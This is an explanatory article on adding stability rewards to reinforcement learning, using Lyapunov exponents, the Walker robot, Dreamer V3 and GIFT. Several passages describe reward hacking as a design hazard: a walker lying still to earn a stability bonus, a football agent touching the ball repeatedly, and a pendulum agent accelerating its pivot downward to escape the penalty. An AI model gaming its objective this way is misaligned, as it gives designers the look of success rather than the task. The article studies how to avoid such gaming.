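# Rewards for stable trajectories in reinforcement learning, and how they distort the task

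## What a stability reward is and why it can conflict with the task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. A designer writes the reward, normally to describe a task such as winning a game or moving a robot arm to a target. Sometimes the designer adds a stability reward, which is extra reward for behaving stably, because a robot that does its task in a simulator is of little use elsewhere if it twitches or falls over when nudged slightly. A stability reward can help a lot, but it can also teach the agent to neglect the task, because a robot can be very stable while lying motionless on the floor.

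### A simulated walking robot

A robot called the Walker is a convenient example because researchers have studied its stability closely. It belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of standard test problems described in *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020). The Walker is a torso on two legs that moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways.

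The Walker robot's state at each moment is a list of 18 numbers: the horizontal position, height and tilt of the torso, the angles of two hips, two knees and two ankles, and how fast each of these nine quantities is changing. An action is a list of six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy.

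A policy acts on the environment and reacts to the resulting changes. Engineers call the policy and environment together the closed loop and treat them as one dynamical system. Stability is a property of this whole loop. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that tiny disturbances to the Walker neither grow nor shrink on average when it has no controller, but grow when a trained policy controls it.

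The job itself enters through the task reward, also called the extrinsic reward. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) gives a formula for the walking task, in a re-implementation of it:

r_task = (3 × standing + upright) / 4 × move

"Standing" depends on the height of the torso, "upright" on its tilt, and "move" on its forward speed. Height counts for three times as much as tilt. Because the formula multiplies by "move" instead of adding it, a robot that stands perfectly but goes nowhere earns only the value of the move factor at zero speed. Rewards in the suite lie between 0 and 1 per step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum total is 1,000. Tassa and colleagues regard a total below 800 as clearly sub-optimal.

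The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 that receives a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. The reward is worth 0.86 if the agent arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also suggests interpreting γ in terms of the agent's expected lifetime, which is about 100 steps when γ = 0.99. At that value, a fall 500 steps away has less than one per cent of the weight of a fall now, so the discounted return barely penalises an action whose bad consequences take that long to appear.

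### Adding a stability term

An intrinsic reward pays for some feature of the agent's behaviour or experience regardless of whether the job gets done. Most intrinsic rewards in the literature encourage exploration by paying the agent to visit unfamiliar states. A stability term is an intrinsic reward that usually pulls the other way. It is an added reward or penalty computed from how stable, predictable or smooth the trajectory is, and the agent then trains on the sum:

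r = r_task + β · r_stab

The weight β sets how much the stability term counts. At β = 0 the agent is rewarded only for the task, and as β grows the stability term dominates. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) used this form for an energy-management problem, adding a reward for predictable states to a reward for energy use, with a weight of about 0.12 chosen by tuning. That value does not transfer to other problems, such as a walking robot, because a weight has meaning only relative to the units of the two rewards it balances. For example, halving the scale of the stability term while doubling β leaves the total reward unchanged.

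### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers use "stability" for at least three different properties of behaviour, and rewarding one does not necessarily produce the others.

In control theory, a system is stable if disturbances die out. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) calls a policy stable if it can guide the system back to an equilibrium, or back to its intended trajectory, after a perturbation. For example, if the Walker is pushed mid-stride, a stable policy brings it back into its stride. The standard measure of stability is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate. *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward* (Andrejev, 2026) proposes using that rate directly as the reward for balancing a pendulum.

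Other work rewards predictable states. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) fits a probability model to the states the agent has seen so far in an episode, then rewards the agent with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the newest state. The negative of this reward is called surprise. The agent learns to find familiar situations and stay in them. The formula doesn't include nudges, but in a world that keeps disturbing the agent, it will have to learn to resist them.

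Roboticists often care most about smooth motion. A policy can score well by sending rapidly alternating commands to the motors. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning tends to find such high-frequency solutions, which look bad and fail on real hardware. The usual remedy is to penalize how much the action changes from one step to the next.

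A trajectory can have some of these properties and lack others. A regular gait is predictable because the same poses recur with every stride, but the robot keeps moving, so a penalty on movement would lower its reward. Whether the gait is predictable also depends on what the designer measures. The Walker's policy normally receives an observation with 24 entries, which *Residual Reward Models* (2025) lists as body-part orientations, torso height and velocities. These entries don't include horizontal position, so walking appears as a repeating cycle. If horizontal position is added, a robot that walks forward keeps reaching positions it has never been in, and a surprise-based reward would penalize walking itself.

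Staying in a familiar region doesn't mean that disturbances die out, either. Young and Pugeault trained an algorithm called Dreamer V3 to balance a pole on a cart. The pole stayed within a small region that earned high reward, so its states would have had low surprise under a model of past states. Yet two runs that began 10⁻⁴ units apart drifted onto visibly different paths inside that region. Smoothness can even make recovery harder. Filtering a robot's actions removes the jitter, but according to the paper on the action Jacobian penalty, it also significantly weakens the response to a push, because recovery requires a quick change of action.

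A robot that has fallen over and stopped moving does well on all three counts. Its state repeats exactly and its actions don't change. A small disturbance doesn't grow, though it may not vanish either. If something pushes the body a millimetre along the floor, it stays there. A policy that avoids the task by doing nothing or holding still is called an idle policy, and it is the natural baseline for any stability reward. If the idle policy scores better on the stability term than a competent walker, then only the task reward favours walking.

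Papers on reinforcement learning also speak of stable training, meaning a learning curve that rises without collapsing. Young and Pugeault distinguish this from stable trajectories by what is disturbed. They perturb the robot's state while holding a trained policy fixed, whereas work on training looks at small changes to the policy's parameters, which every training update makes. The two kinds of stability can affect each other. Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that, when the closed loop is chaotic enough, the return becomes a fractal function of the policy's parameters, so one small update may change the return drastically. But training can go well and still produce a policy whose nearby trajectories diverge.

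### Why a good walker can be unstable

Young and Pugeault's high-scoring walkers were very sensitive to small changes in their starting position. In one test, they took a walker trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, and ran it several times from the same position, changing only the torso angle, by at most 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps the runs had diverged significantly, and the total reward varied a lot between them. Randomness couldn't explain the differences, because neither the simulator nor the policy contained any.

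One explanation is that the task reward leaves out most of the Walker's state. The walking reward depends only on torso height, torso tilt and forward speed, which are three of the 18 state variables. The other 15 include every joint angle. The legs still have to hold the torso up, but many different sequences of hip, knee and ankle angles do this equally well and earn the same reward. The agent gains nothing by returning to one particular sequence after a disturbance, so it may never learn to. In their later work on GIFT, a method for stabilising trained policies, Young and Pugeault make this argument for a simulated humanoid, whose walking reward also covers only the height, angle and speed of the torso. In the run they illustrate, the rest of the robot's state, which was uncontrolled, became chaotic, and the instability reduced the task reward once the robot fell over.

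In the 2024 experiments, two of the three algorithms produced damped behaviour on simple tasks that reward holding a fixed position, such as balancing the pole, and all three produced chaos on the walking and running tasks. These results fit the explanation above, but the simple tasks also have four state variables instead of 18 and no feet striking the ground, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on the simple tasks, with the same rewards, so a reward that specifies the whole state is not enough by itself to prevent chaos, though it may still be necessary.

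The GIFT experiments are closer to a clean test because they keep the body the same and change the reward. Young and Pugeault further trained existing policies on a reward that covers every observed variable. Afterwards, nearby trajectories separated more slowly in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of task and algorithm. An under-specified task reward therefore seems to be a cause of instability, and probably an important one, but not the only one.

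### The dilemma

Every stability term a designer adds to the reward either changes which policy is best or leaves it unchanged, so adding one is not enough by itself.

A stability reward can make the optimal policy more stable only if it changes which policy is optimal. Potential-based shaping, under certain conditions, adds a reward that leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, so if the best walking policy was unstable before, it remains unstable. If the added reward does change the optimum, the new optimal policy may walk badly or not at all.

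The dilemma is less severe in practice than in theory. Training seldom reaches the true optimum, so a term that leaves the optimum unchanged may still steer learning towards a better policy than it would otherwise have found. And if many gaits earn the same task reward and some of them are stable, a very small β could favour a stable one with almost no loss of task reward. Whether this is true for a given robot is an empirical question.

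A numerical example shows what happens when it isn't. A good Walker policy earns a task reward of about 0.95 per step. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose walking incurs an unweighted stability penalty of 0.5 per step, while idling gets no task reward and no penalty. At β = 1, walking totals 0.45 per step and idling totals 0, so the robot should walk. At β = 2, walking totals −0.05, so the best available policy is to lie down.

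The conflict also occurs in milder forms. *Athena-WBC* (2026) trains humanoid robots to copy recorded movements. Without the smoothness penalties in the reward, the robots copied unfamiliar movements more successfully, but their actions changed nearly three times as fast (the measure of action rate rose from 0.54 to 1.46) and the measure of jerk roughly quadrupled. The penalties made the robots' actions smoother but reduced task performance, a tradeoff that may well be worthwhile on hardware that jitter would damage.

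Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the reward as written but does badly at what its designer wanted. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A walker that lies down to collect a stability bonus is also reward hacking. Plain task rewards can be hacked too, so when Tassa and colleagues built the Control Suite, they ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the designs until they found no exploits. Adding a stability term creates a new reward that has not been tested this way.

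Anyone who wants to use a stability reward starts by measuring how unstable the trained policy is, then constructs the stability term and decides whether it may change which policy is best. The next step is to set the term's weight relative to the task reward, and the last is to check whether the resulting policy exploits the term.

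## Measuring instability before adding a reward

A policy's task score doesn't reveal whether it is unstable, so a designer has to measure the maximal Lyapunov exponent separately.

If two runs of the policy start a tiny distance d₀ apart, the distance between them after t steps is roughly

d_t ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

where λ is the exponent. The gap grows if λ is positive, shrinks if it is negative and persists if it is zero. The exact definition takes two limits:

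λ = lim(t→∞) lim(d₀→0) (1/t) · ln(d_t / d₀)

The order of the limits matters because a robot's joints only bend so far, which keeps the gap between two runs from growing forever. If t went to infinity while d₀ stayed fixed, the logarithm would level off and every bounded system would appear to have an exponent of zero or less.

For Dreamer V3 on the Walker's walking task, Young and Pugeault measured an exponent of 0.1614 per step. At that rate the gap grows by about 17.5 per cent per step and doubles every 4.3 steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an error of 10⁻⁴ reaches size 1 after ln(10,000) / 0.1614 ≈ 57 steps. An error of that size is large, since one radian at a single joint is 57 degrees. A better sensor doesn't help much, because making the initial error a hundred times smaller adds only another 29 steps.

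The reciprocal 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, which Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, describe as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. For this Walker it is about 6 steps. That is too pessimistic if the initial error is tiny, because how far ahead predictions remain useful depends on the initial error as well as the exponent. An error of 10⁻⁴ grows to only 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ in that time.

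### The Benettin procedure

A computer can't take the two limits directly, so Young and Pugeault used a numerical method that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980. In its simplest form, with Young and Pugeault's settings, it works like this:

1. Choose a starting state and make a copy of it, displaced by 10⁻⁴.
2. Run the policy from both states for 10 steps.
3. Record the logarithm of the new gap divided by 10⁻⁴.
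4. Move the copy back to a distance of 10⁻⁴ from the original, keeping the direction of the gap, and continue from there.
5. Repeat until 1,000 steps have passed, then add up the 100 logarithms and divide by 1,000.
6. Do the same from 20 starting states and average the results.

In the Walker example, the gap grows from 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁴ over each block of 10 steps. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two gaps is 1.61, or 0.161 per step.

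The rescaling in step 4 keeps the gap small enough to approximate an infinitesimal one. Without it, the Walker's gap would reach size 1 after 57 steps and level off. The logarithm would then stay near 9.2, and dividing it by 1,000 steps would give an exponent of 0.009, about 17 times too small. Young and Pugeault also varied the number of blocks and starting states, and found that the estimates settled by 100 blocks and 20 starting states.

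The procedure needs a simulator because it repeatedly resets the robot to an exact state. On a physical robot, the best substitute is probably to repeat a run from nearly the same position and compare the recordings.

### Stable, chaotic and unstable systems

A system with N state variables has N exponents. As the system runs, a tiny ball of starting states stretches along some axes and shrinks along others, and each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. The maximal exponent is the growth rate of the fastest-growing axis, and the sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of the ball's volume. To estimate all the exponents, Young and Pugeault followed one perturbation per state variable, or 18 for the Walker. Every 10 steps they made the perturbations perpendicular to each other again, because otherwise all of them would turn towards the fastest-growing direction.

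| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Classification | Behaviour of nearby trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | They converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | They separate but stay within a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | They separate without settling into such a region |

A chaotic walker can therefore keep walking. Its poses stay within the range of a walking gait, but an approximate starting state is not enough to predict its pose a few seconds later.

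Young and Pugeault count an exponent of exactly zero as stable, although a disturbance then persists instead of dying out. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that a positive exponent doesn't prove chaos, because an unstable equilibrium can also produce one. For example, if a pole is standing exactly upright with no controller, even the slightest nudge grows, but the pole just falls over rather than moving chaotically.

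### How unstable trained policies are

Young and Pugeault's 2024 experiments tested Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven Control Suite tasks, with three random seeds per combination, for a total of 63 policies. Only SAC and TD3 avoided chaos, and only on the three simplest tasks. The Dreamer V3 figures show how much the degree of chaos varied. The last column applies the 57-step calculation to each task.

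| Task | Total reward (maximum 1,000) | Maximal exponent per step | Steps for an error to grow from 10⁻⁴ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point mass to a target | 869.5 | 0.0326 | 283 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 978.6 | 0.0249 | 370 |
| Swing the pole up, then balance it | 781.4 | 0.0149 | 618 |
| Walker: stand | 973.0 | 0.1688 | 55 |
| Walker: walk | 948.6 | 0.1614 | 57 |
| Walker: run | 646.3 | 0.1345 | 68 |
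| Cheetah: run | 737.7 | 0.0337 | 273 |

The Walker's exponent was highest when it only had to stand, so fast movement can't be the main cause of the chaos. The Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, has 18 state variables like the Walker, yet its exponent was close to that of the point mass, which has four. So the number of state variables doesn't determine the degree of chaos by itself.

Trajectories can diverge in state without diverging in reward. For example, two walkers at different points in their stride can earn the same amount. Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often regular even though individual trajectories aren't. Their example is the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaos. Two nearly identical starting values soon give unrelated sequences, but both spend the same fraction of their time in each region.

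To check whether rewards diverged, Young and Pugeault treated the sequence of rewards as a trajectory and measured its exponent. The exponent was negative on the three simple tasks, even for Dreamer V3, so the rewards converged although the states didn't. It was positive on the walking and running tasks, which fits the large differences in total reward between the SAC walker's nearly identical runs.

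### The passive controller

Young and Pugeault also tested a controller that takes no actions. Its maximal exponent was 0 in all seven tasks, while every trained walker had a positive exponent. By this measure, the inactive controller was more stable than every trained walker.

For the Walker, 0 is the best possible score. If someone shifts the robot a millimetre forward, it will move exactly as it would have, a millimetre further along, because the floor is the same there and the standard observation doesn't include horizontal position. This shift never shrinks, so no policy using this observation can have a maximal exponent below 0. Leaving horizontal position out of the measured state would make negative exponents possible, but a robot lying still would keep its advantage over any gait whose disturbances grow.

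In the simple tasks, by contrast, the controller can see and correct every state variable, and the SAC and TD3 policies with negative exponents were more stable than the passive controller. Whether competence conflicts with a low exponent therefore depends on the task.

The GIFT experiments of 2026 include the same comparison, though not by design. Young and Pugeault trained SAC and another standard algorithm, PPO, on a simulated humanoid, and estimated the exponents from the simulator's derivatives, starting from 100 states. Before any stabilising, SAC earned 919.6 on the walking task with an exponent of 0.1918. PPO had a lower exponent, 0.0117, but earned only 27.6, which means it had hardly learned to walk. Choosing between them by exponent would therefore favour PPO, even though it did far worse on the task.

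A policy can perform well without being very chaotic, though. On the Walker's standing task, PPO earned a reward of 959.2 with an exponent of 0.0084. That is roughly a twentieth of the exponent reported for Dreamer V3 on the same task in 2024, but the comparison is imprecise because the two studies used different simulator versions and estimation methods.

Training can reduce instability. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied policies with an internal memory on mazes and simple video games. Over 1,000 steps, the gap between pairs of slightly different trajectories shrank under trained policies and grew under randomly initialised ones. The trained policies had settled into limit cycles, which are closed loops that nearby trajectories approach, and they returned to these loops after a disturbance to either the environment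 or the memory. But these environments restart whenever an episode ends, while the policy keeps its memory, and Li and colleagues argue that the regular restarts help create the loops. The Walker has no such restarts during a run.

The measurement also needs to include the policy's reactions. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) calculate open-loop exponents, which describe how disturbances would grow if the agent didn't correct for them. By that measure, a humanoid is least stable when standing upright, which is also the posture from which it can walk, run or hop. When they rewarded agents only for high open-loop exponents, chains of pendulums swung themselves up and balanced at 99 per cent of full height. A designer who measured instability without the policy's corrections would therefore treat good balance as a problem.

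### When the return becomes fractal

Wang and colleagues showed that, for deterministic policies, the discount factor γ affects how chaotic the closed loop must be before the return can become fractal.

Two runs that start a distance δ apart are about δe^(λt) apart after t steps. Their rewards differ by about the same amount, but discounting multiplies that difference by γ^t, giving δe^((λ + ln γ)t). If λ is less than −ln γ, the discounted differences shrink over time and their sum is proportional to δ, so halving the initial distance halves the difference in return.

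If λ is greater than −ln γ, the contributions grow until the gap reaches its full size, at about step T = ln(1/δ)/λ. The rewards of the two runs are unrelated from then on, and the discount factor at that point is γ^T, which equals δ^α with

α = −ln γ / λ

The return can therefore change by an amount proportional to δ^α, where α is less than 1. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for a change of size δ in the policy's parameters. A function that reaches this bound has no well-defined slope for policy-gradient algorithms to follow, and its graph can be a fractal that is jagged at every scale.

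All seven of Dreamer V3's exponents are above the threshold −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. For the walking task, α is 0.062, so making a parameter change a million times smaller reduces the bound on its effect by a factor of only 2.4.

The theorem limits how rough the return can be, but the return may be smoother than that limit. For example, a constant reward gives a perfectly smooth return however chaotic the robot is. Wang and colleagues also note that the return is smooth if the horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable, though it may still be too steep for this smoothness to help in practice.

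They therefore tested the prediction on policies with random parameters. They applied random perturbations of various sizes to the parameters and measured how quickly the variance of the return shrank as the perturbations got smaller. On a single pendulum, which isn't chaotic, the variance fell almost exactly as a smooth function requires. On the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9, and the curve was even rougher with γ = 0.99. The return of a one-legged hopping robot was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 and completely jagged at γ = 0.99.

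Dreamer V3 nevertheless learned to walk with an exponent 16 times the threshold, so a rough return doesn't make training impossible. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) offers an explanation for algorithms that try random actions during training. The randomness averages the return over many nearby possibilities, which smooths it. This can also remove a good solution that is a narrow peak in the return, as it is for a quadrotor drone. Rudd-Jones and colleagues propose learning the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, because the distribution can vary more smoothly from state to state. Their guarantee assumes some randomness or uncertainty, so it fails for a chaotic system that is deterministic and fully observed.

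### What the exponent leaves out

The exponent describes infinitesimal disturbances, so it can't predict whether a robot will withstand a shove. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) shows how little a guarantee based on local growth rates may cover. For a policy that balanced a pendulum very well, the paper derives a bound on how far two nearby runs could separate in 20 steps. The bound guarantees a final separation below 0.05 only if the initial disturbance is smaller than 3 × 10⁻⁸. The pendulum can probably withstand far larger pushes, but confirming this requires testing it with larger pushes.

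The exponent is also a long-run average, so it could still be negative for a policy that magnifies a stumble a hundredfold over half a second and then recovers. If the robot hits the floor during that half-second, it won't recover. Growth over a short window is more informative here, as is growth from the worst starting state instead of the average one.

Measuring the exponent is not a substitute for testing a policy under sensor noise, because noise recurs at every step, while the Benettin procedure measures how one displacement evolves. Young and Pugeault tested noise separately by adding random errors to every observation. They compared plain Dreamer V3 with a version trained to keep its predicted trajectories close together. On the Walker's standing task, the modified version had a much lower exponent (0.0654 instead of 0.1688) but did no better under noise. On the pole swing-up task,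 its exponent was higher (0.0235 instead of 0.0149), yet it did better under noise, though it also scored higher without noise.

Finally, a robot can have a low exponent and still have settled into the wrong behaviour. Nasir and Zenati tested for this problem in a publicly available policy for landing a simulated spacecraft. They started many runs from random positions and recorded where each ended up. Some runs reached the landing pad, but more collected in two other regions, whose combined pull was 3.9 times that of the pad by their measure. When they restarted the policy inside those regions, it never reached the pad. They set the lander's initial speed and tilt to zero in all these tests, so the regions may trap it less often in normal flight. But a stability reward wouldn't penalise them, since a spacecraft that reliably returns to the wrong place is stable.

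## Rewards built from diverging trajectories

Rewarding an agent directly for lowering a high exponent is difficult because the exponent is a long-run average, whereas a learning algorithm needs feedback at every step. Researchers therefore replace the exponent with a quantity they can compute during training, and their choice of quantity determines what the agent can exploit.

### Rewarding a low exponent

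The most direct attempt is Andrejev's pendulum experiment. A 30 cm rod with a weight at the top stands on a pivot that can move up and down but not sideways. Physicists have long known that shaking the pivot fast enough makes the upright position stable, an arrangement called the Kapitza pendulum. For this rod, the pivot needs a root-mean-square speed of about 1.7 metres per second. Andrejev tested whether an agent could discover this method by itself. In an earlier attempt, an agent penalised for the squared angle from vertical had failed, either letting the rod fall or accelerating the pivot downwards without limit.

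If φ is the rod's angle from vertical and a is the pivot's downward acceleration, the rod follows

φ″ = (1 − a) · sin φ

with acceleration in multiples of gravity and time in units of 0.175 seconds. A small disturbance δ to the angle follows a similar equation:

δ″ = (1 − a) · δ · cos φ

When the pivot is still and the rod is almost upright, a is zero and cos φ is close to 1, so δ grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per time unit. This rate equals 5.7 per second, so δ grows roughly fourfold in a quarter of a second.

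Every 5 milliseconds, Andrejev calculated the exponent over a window of 0.25 seconds and used its negative as the agent's reward. This reward depends on the recent past, but standard algorithms are designed for states that contain everything relevant to the reward, so Andrejev included the last 50 time steps in the state. Each step contributes five numbers (the pivot's height and speed, the sine and cosine of the rod's angle, and its rate of turning), so the state contains 250 numbers.

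The exponent couldn't serve as the whole reward, because the agent would have found the trivial solution of accelerating the pivot downwards faster than gravity. This makes 1 − a negative, so the rod behaves as if gravity pointed up and has no tendency to topple. But even at exactly the acceleration of gravity, the pivot would fall 4.9 metres in one second.

Andrejev closed this loophole with a penalty for leaving the centre:

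r = −λ − 100 · z²⁰ / (1 + z²⁰)

where λ is the exponent over the window and z is the pivot's displacement divided by 10 cm. The twentieth power makes the penalty negligible near the centre and steep at the edge. It is 1.1 at 8 cm, 10.8 at 9 cm and 50 at 10 cm. Going further ended the episode with a reward of −1,000. A pivot that starts at rest and accelerates downwards at the rate of gravity would reach this limit in about 0.14 seconds.

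With this reward, the agent quickly learned to stay within the limits and then slowly learned to balance. In the run that Andrejev illustrates, the rod started 10° from vertical and was already falling. The agent stopped the fall at 15° and then reduced the swing to ±0.01°. An ordinary Kapitza pendulum, with its pivot shaking at the same frequency, started at 1° and kept swinging because the simulation has no friction.

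Andrejev also trained an agent with the same algorithm and boundary penalty but replaced the exponent with 25φ². This agent kept the rod upright too, so the squared angle can't have been the only reason for the earlier failure. But the rod moved chaotically around the vertical, with a far larger swing. A likely reason is that the squared angle is nearly flat near zero. The penalty is 0.76 at 10° but only 0.008 at 1°, so the agent gains almost nothing by removing the last degree of swing. The exponent is a growth rate, so it doesn't shrink with the swing.

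The exponent reward is flawed in a different way, since its optimum isn't the upright position. The rod settled 0.25° off vertical, although Andrejev's abstract describes it as strictly upright.

Andrejev's derivation explains why a lean can score better. It separates the rod's motion into a fast vibration and a slow drift, then averages over the vibration. If the rod holds a constant average angle φₛ while the pivot repeats the same motion, the exponent is

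λ = (|sin φₛ| / √cos φₛ) · √(1 + A · cos² φₛ)

where A measures how much the pivot's upward and downward movements differ. At φₛ = 0 the first factor vanishes, so an exactly upright rod has an exponent of zero at best. The reason is physical. Vertical motion of the pivot turns the rod with a strength proportional to sin φ, so it has no effect on a vertical rod and can't damp its swing.

The exponent falls below zero only if the rod leans and the pivot responds to the speed of the disturbance. With symmetrical shaking, A is zero and the formula gives a positive exponent for any lean. An asymmetrical motion can make the expression under the second root negative, in which case disturbances oscillate without growing and the exponent is zero again. Andrejev predicted from this that the agent would choose a small nonzero angle. The value of 0.25° doesn't follow from the derivation, and Andrejev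 leaves open whether that angle minimises the exponent.

The error is tiny here, because a lean of 0.25° moves the tip of the rod by 1.3 mm. The squared angle has exactly the right optimum but produced the worse controller. A designer may reasonably accept a slightly wrong optimum if the agent gets much closer to it.

The reward may not measure what it should. The equation for δ treats the pivot's acceleration as a fixed function of time, so it leaves out how the policy would react to the disturbance. In such an equation, if disturbances shrink in one direction, they always grow in another, so the maximal exponent can't be negative however good the policy is. A reading over 0.25 seconds can be negative, because Andrejev follows only one starting direction, the one in which disturbances to an uncontrolled rod grow fastest. The agent may therefore earn some of its reward by shrinking that disturbance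 rather than disturbances in general. The real swing did die down, so the reward worked in this case, but it might not on another system.

The exponent also doesn't distinguish an upright rod from a hanging one. A rod hanging motionless below a still pivot has an exponent of zero, which is the best score an exactly upright rod can get. Andrejev's agent probably never found this solution because each episode started with the rod nearly upright and lasted only a second or two, and a frictionless rod keeps swinging after it falls.

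### Penalising divergence in imagined futures

The Walker is too complex for a one-line disturbance equation, so Young and Pugeault (2024) used a learned model instead. Their method modifies Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns to predict its environment and trains the policy on imagined trajectories of 15 steps.

The model's predictions contain some randomness, and so do the policy's actions, so imagining the future twice from the same state gives two different results. Young and Pugeault imagine it three times. At each step they compute the variance across the three futures, both for the predicted states and for the model's internal memory, then sum these variances over the 15 steps. They add the sum to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

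policy loss = Dreamer's usual loss + Σ [Var(Sₜ) + Var(Hₜ)]

Sₜ stands for the three predicted states at step t and Hₜ for the three internal memories. Dreamer's usual loss still contains the task reward, so the policy has to balance task reward against stability.

The variance is related to the exponent because a chaotic system magnifies small random differences. At the standing Walker's original exponent of 0.1688, a difference grows 12.6-fold in 15 steps, which makes the variance about 158 times larger. After the change, the exponent is 0.0654 and the variance grows only sevenfold.

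The agent can also lower the variance without making anything more stable, by acting less randomly or by staying in situations that the model predicts confidently. Young and Pugeault describe the agent as optimising its confidence in future trajectories, and they warn that the method may work less well where the model predicts poorly. A robot lying still would have almost no variance, since all three futures would look the same, and only the task reward discourages this.

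The formula has no adjustable weight, so the balance between the two depends on units. The variance of a length in centimetres, for example, is 10,000 times its variance in metres.

| Task | Exponent, original | Exponent, modified | Reward, original | Reward, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point mass to a target | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
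| Swing the pole up, then balance it | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker: stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker: walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker: run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah: run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. When the Walker is standing, an error of 10⁻⁴ now takes 141 steps to grow to size 1 instead of 55, which is a real improvement. When it is walking, the error takes 66 steps instead of 57, which probably makes little practical difference.

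None of the agents became idle, and task reward rose in four tasks and fell in three. The largest loss was on Cheetah Run, where reward fell 8.5 per cent, from 737.7 to 675.2, while the exponent fell 16 per cent. Young and Pugeault also found that the modified version did about as well as the original under sensor noise on this task, so it lost reward without becoming more robust to the noise. The Walker's running reward rose 8.1 per cent. Each task had only three training runs, so some of these gains and losses may be due to chance.

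The results under noise are more encouraging. Young and Pugeault tested six tasks with noisy observations, and the modified version did significantly better on four and about the same on the other two, Cheetah Run and the standing Walker.

### Following the best run

GIFT (Young and Pugeault, 2026) makes trajectories converge by training the policy to follow one of them. It works with any standard algorithm and doesn't estimate divergence.

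The method starts from a policy that has already learned the task. Young and Pugeault run it for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting positions and keep the run with the highest total task reward. This becomes the reference trajectory. They then discard the task reward and continue training on a new one, which works like this:

1. Find the point on the reference trajectory closest to the robot's current observation.
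2. Take the next point on the reference trajectory as the target.
3. Let the robot act, and measure the distance d between its new observation and the target.
4. Pay a reward of 1 / ((κd)² + 1), where κ = √(17/3).

The reward is 1 if the robot hits the target exactly, 0.41 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The distance covers every observed variable, so small errors add up. If each of the Walker's 24 observations is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.49 and the reward is 0.42. Including every observed variable addresses the weakness of the ordinary walking reward, which leaves most of the body unconstrained.

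Two runs that start close together usually have the same reference points as targets, so following those points well brings the runs together. Differences in timing are an exception. If one robot is two steps behind another in the same gait, its targets are also two steps behind, so it gains nothing by catching up. This may be one reason the exponents come close to zero after GIFT but never drop below it.

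Doing nothing scores badly if the reference trajectory is good. Suppose the reference shows the Walker moving forward at 1 metre per second. A motionless robot's error is at least 1 in the velocity observation alone, so it can't earn more than 0.15 per step. That low score depends entirely on the reference trajectory, however, because the task reward is gone.

Young and Pugeault tested GIFT on policies trained with SAC and PPO. Leaving aside the Walker's standing task, their results were:

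| Algorithm and task | Task reward before | Task reward after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Walker: walk | 975.7 | 974.4 | 0.0661 | 0.0047 |
| SAC, Walker: run | 758.8 | 735.1 | 0.0841 | 0.0106 |
| SAC, Humanoid: stand | 937.1 | 961.7 | 0.0654 | 0.0057 |
| SAC, Humanoid: walk | 919.6 | 939.7 | 0.1918 | 0.0034 |
| SAC, Humanoid: run | 282.1 | 345.5 | 0.2058 | 0.0040 |
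| PPO, Walker: walk | 960.5 | 903.8 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| PPO, Walker: run | 656.2 | 634.9 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| PPO, Humanoid: stand | 83.5 | 13.3 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| PPO, Humanoid: walk | 27.6 | 3.7 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
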